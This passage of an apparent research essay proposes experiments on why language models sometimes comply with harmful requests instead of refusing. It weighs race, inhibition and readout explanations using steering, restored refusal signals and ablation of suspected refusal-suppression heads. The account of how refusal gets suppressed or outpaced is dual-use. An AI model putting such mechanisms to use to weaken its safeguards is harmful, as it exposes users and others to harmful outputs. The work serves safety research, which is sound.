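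Kwon has already tested part of this design with the harm signal, whose effect faded in the second half of the response. Restoring the signal over the first half worked about as well as restoring it throughout, but restoring it at the first token alone recovered only 9%. Restoration therefore works best early in the response but over many tokens, which is a poor fit for both a decision at a single token and steady accumulation to the end. Restoring the refusal signal at the same positions would show whether the late failures come only from a weaker link between harm and refusal.

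### A permitted neutral response

When refusal and compliance are the only outcomes measured, suppressing one looks the same as boosting the other. A fourth experiment would permit a response that is neither, such as counting the words in the request or copying its first sentence. The instructions should let the model begin its response in its own words, because requiring a single-letter answer can almost eliminate refusal.

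Researchers would first measure how often the model complies, refuses or gives a neutral response. They would then change a suspected cause of the failure, for example by ablating the proposed refusal suppression heads or adding a reason to comply. Boosting compliance should leave the odds of refusal against the neutral response unchanged, whereas suppressing refusal should lower them. If the failure is in readout, changing the internal refusal signal should not change the odds among any of the responses.

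Offering a neutral response might itself alter the competition between refusing and complying, for example if a model uses it as a polite way to decline. As a control, experimenters can compare the odds of refusing versus complying when the neutral option is available and when it isn't. If the odds change much, the option isn't neutral between the two.

The sampling study gives a reason to classify the responses by meaning. Of the 715 greedy refusals that Howard and colleagues' prefix check missed, 37% opened by deflecting the request, for example with a disclaimer, and 26% opened by objecting to it. These openings look different from "I'm sorry", but the classifiers counted the full responses as refusals. Treating these openings as neutral could make a change in wording look like suppression.

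### Crossing strength with timing

The fifth experiment would vary the strength and timing of the refusal signal separately, to test whether a strong signal that arrives late has the same effect as a weak one that arrives early. Researchers could add a refusal direction at three strengths, with several starting points and durations. As controls, they would add random directions with the same strengths and timings, and repeat the same manipulations on harmless requests.

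In a race with a fixed deadline and no leak, only the total added evidence matters. The earlier example had 25 layers, a noise level of 0.5 and a starting point of −2.5. If the only evidence for refusal is what the researcher adds, adding 0.1 per layer for 20 layers or 0.2 per layer for 10 layers puts refusal ahead 42% of the time. Adding 0.2 per layer for 20 layers raises this to 73%.

A leak would give later evidence more weight, while strong competition would give earlier evidence more weight. If compliance can reach a threshold before the deadline, evidence that arrives after it does so should have no effect. If the readout explanation is right, a brief signal at the right token should work better than a longer one elsewhere, which should not work at all. If a stop process either starts or doesn't, a stronger signal should make it start more often without changing how it develops afterwards.

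In Kwon's experiment, doubling the strength of the added evidence did not make up for starting it in the second half of the response, so the total amount can't be all that matters. Early commitment, competition and selective readout could all explain this result, so telling them apart requires testing every combination of strength and starting point.

*Beyond Token Positions* tested the position and the timing of refusal words in separate experiments. With diffusion language models, researchers could vary both independently in the same experiment, changing the denoising step at which the model commits a refusal phrase and the phrase's position in the text while keeping its wording fixed. The result would support a race over denoising time if only the step matters, and readout if certain positions work at every step.

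Experiments should also vary the strength of compliance. *Inseparability of Go and Stop in Inhibitory Control* found that people's stopping depended on how easily they could tell the go stimuli apart. Researchers could compare tasks that are easy for a model with equally harmful tasks that are difficult for it. If the race is fully independent, difficulty should change when compliance finishes but not how long refusal takes.

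### The predictions together

The table gives each explanation's most distinctive predictions. Inhibition has two entries in several rows because a failed stop process and a suppressed refusal signal behave differently.

| Experiment | Race | Inhibition | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed cue | A stronger cue works at longer delays, shifting the whole curve | Some failures remain at zero delay, or the answer weakens without stopping | Refusal depends on the token after the cue, not the length of the delay |
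| Separate probes | Compliance rises further in failures, with little change in refusal | Refusal falls early, or compliance dips and recovers | Refusal stays as high in failures as in successes |
| Restored refusal | The effect shrinks as compliance builds up | The effect jumps after a suppressing component | The effect depends on the kind of token |
| Neutral response | Boosting compliance leaves refusal-to-neutral odds unchanged | Removing suppression raises refusal-to-neutral odds | Changing the internal signal leaves all the odds unchanged |
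| Strength and timing | Strength can make up for lost time until the model commits | A stronger signal starts the stop process more often, or overcomes suppression | A brief signal works at the right token and fails elsewhere |

No single row is decisive. For example, if the model commits very early in a race, the result could look like a readout failure in the delayed-cue experiment, but inserting a header late in the answer should not restore refusal. If the header starts a new race, the explanation combines race and readout.

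### Models that can fit anything

A good fit to the results would not establish a race. In *Unfalsifiability and Mutual Translatability of Major Modeling Schemes for Choice Reaction Time*, Jones and Dzhafarov (2014) proved that the diffusion model and the linear ballistic accumulator can each match any pattern of choices and response times if the rates at which evidence builds up can vary from trial to trial without restriction.

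Suppose a model refuses 30% of requests, settling on refusal at layer 12, and complies with the other 70%, settling on compliance at layer 20. Two accumulators that start at 0 and have a threshold of 10 can fit this perfectly if we give refusal a rate of 10/12 per layer on 30% of requests, give compliance a rate of 10/20 per layer on the rest, and always set the losing rate to zero. The same method would fit any other percentages and layers equally well.

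Jones and Dzhafarov conclude that the predictions come from assumptions about how the rates vary, such as a normal distribution, which researchers usually treat as technical details. *The falsifiability of actual decision-making models* (2014), a commentary on their work, replies that nobody had proposed models with unlimited flexibility, and rejects the claim that distributional assumptions explain the success of existing models. In *Analyzability, Ad Hoc Restrictions, and Excessive Flexibility of Evidence-Accumulation Models* (2014), Jones and Dzhafarov answered this and another commentary and kept to the charge of excessive flexibility.

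The critics have a fair point about psychology, where researchers have used the same restricted models for decades. Their argument is weaker for refusal, because researchers have no established practice for choosing how the rates should vary across requests, so they could try several distributions and report the one that fits.

Sensible restrictions don't entirely prevent different accumulator models from fitting the same data. Jones (2021), in *Flexibility of Evidence-Accumulation Models under Practical Constraints*, required the distribution of rates to have a single peak and to stay the same when people trade accuracy for speed. A linear ballistic accumulator with variable starting points was still equivalent to one with fixed starting points. So if some requests seem to give compliance a larger head start than others, a model with different rates may fit equally well. Researchers would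 have to change the starting point directly, for example with the opening words, and check whether the effect fades over time as a head start should.

The parameters of stopping models are also hard to estimate. In *A Cautionary Note on Evidence-Accumulation Models of Response Inhibition*, Matzke, Logan and Heathcote (2020) simulated data from two such models and fitted the same models to the results. With realistic experimental designs, they could not recover the parameter values they had used to generate the data. An earlier study with 2,160 stop trials per participant had no obvious fitting problems, but fits to a dataset with 144 were unstable.

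Language models can easily supply thousands of trials, though repeated samples of one request can't replace many different requests. Researchers can also look inside the model. *A hybrid approach to dynamic cognitive psychometrics* explains that in people they can only infer the stop process from how often responses escape it and how long those responses take. The paper proposes modelling the go process as accumulating evidence while using a simpler description of stopping times, which would be a sensible first model of refusal too. However, Matzke and colleagues point out that the simpler description can't easily distinguish a stop process that starts late from one that runs slowly.

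Even in people, a stopping task may reveal more about the response than about the stopping. In *Model-based analysis of stop-signal data reveals robust neural and clinical correlates*, Weng, Boyle and colleagues (2026) found robust neural and clinical correlates of evidence accumulation but not of inhibition.

### A fair comparison

The race model in the delayed-cue example is hard to distinguish from ordinary regression. Its formula, Φ((100 − D − S)/40), is a probit regression of refusal on the delay and the type of note. A logistic model with the same two predictors would predict refusal rates within about one percentage point of it. Even a close fit to the refusal curve could therefore never be strong evidence for a race on its own.

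The race model can use the results of one experiment to predict those of another. Suppose the restoration experiment finds that compliance passes the point of no return after 100 tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 40. The race model then predicts that in the delayed-cue experiment, the refusal rate will take at least 80 tokens of delay to fall from 84% to 16%. Variation in the time refusal needs could only make the fall more gradual. A logistic model would have to estimate the slope from the delayed-cue data.

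Researchers could fit the race model to the weak note at every delay and to the strong note at one delay, then predict the strong note's results at the other delays without changing the fitted values. They should compare its errors with those of the logistic model on requests that were not used to fit either model. If the logistic model does equally well, the race explanation may still be true, but the data would not favor it.

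Researchers should fix the predictions, the distributions and the rules for excluding data before the experiment. Verbruggen and colleagues recommend the same for cut-offs in stop-signal studies. Here the rules would cover incoherent responses, the choice of probe and layer, and how many tokens of refusal count as success. Researchers should also set a minimum size for each predicted effect, because with thousands of samples even a trivial shift would be statistically significant.

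The choice of conditions needs similar care. Psychonomic Society's *A case study on the challenges of theory testing in psychology* describes two theories of memory whose predicted curves have different shapes but partly overlap. Experiments with only three or so conditions can produce data that fall in the overlap and favour neither theory. In the delayed-cue example, the predictions of races with and without trigger failures differ by 19 percentage points at zero delay but by only 5 at a delay of 100 tokens. Simulating each explanation beforehand would show which conditions are worth testing.

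Blind analysis would also help. In *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference*, 17 teams analysed the same 14 datasets without knowing what the experimenters had changed. Their conclusions were broadly similar, though the choice of method made some difference, and many of the simpler methods did as well as the complex ones. In a refusal study, one group could boost compliance, suppress refusal or disconnect the readout in a model, and a second group could try to identify which change the first had made. If the second group couldn't identify deliberate changes, its explanation of natural failures would not be credible.

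Different explanations probably apply to different requests. A model might comply with one request because refusal starts late, with another because a component suppresses refusal, and with a third because of an unlucky token. Averaging across requests can hide these differences. If every request switches abruptly from refusal to compliance, but each at a different delay, the average curve will look gradual. Researchers should sample each request many times and examine the curves separately. A mixture model can fit almost any result if its proportions can change freely between conditions, so researchers should keep the proportions fixed unless they have predicted a change.

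### Results that would defeat each explanation

To test the race explanation, researchers could speed up or slow down compliance, keep the type of token constant, and measure how late a cue can still produce refusal. If neither the speed of compliance nor a stronger cue changed that limit, the result would rule out any kind of race. If refusal itself weakened relative to neutral responses as compliance grew, the result would rule out only the independent race.

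The inhibition explanation would fail if experiments showed that neither process affects the other. Strengthening refusal must not change the odds of compliance relative to neutral responses, and strengthening compliance must not change the odds of refusal relative to them. Removing the proposed suppression heads at the moment of failure must also not make refusal more likely relative to neutral responses, even when researchers remove the heads together and prevent later components from compensating.

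In a readout failure, the refusal signal is present but doesn't affect the output as it normally would. To test for this, researchers could increase the signal by an amount that occurs naturally, both in requests the model refuses and in those it wrongly answers. If the logits moved equally in both groups, at ordinary tokens as well as at headers, the readout would be working. The wrong answers would then need another explanation, such as a refusal signal that was too weak or a stronger tendency to comply.
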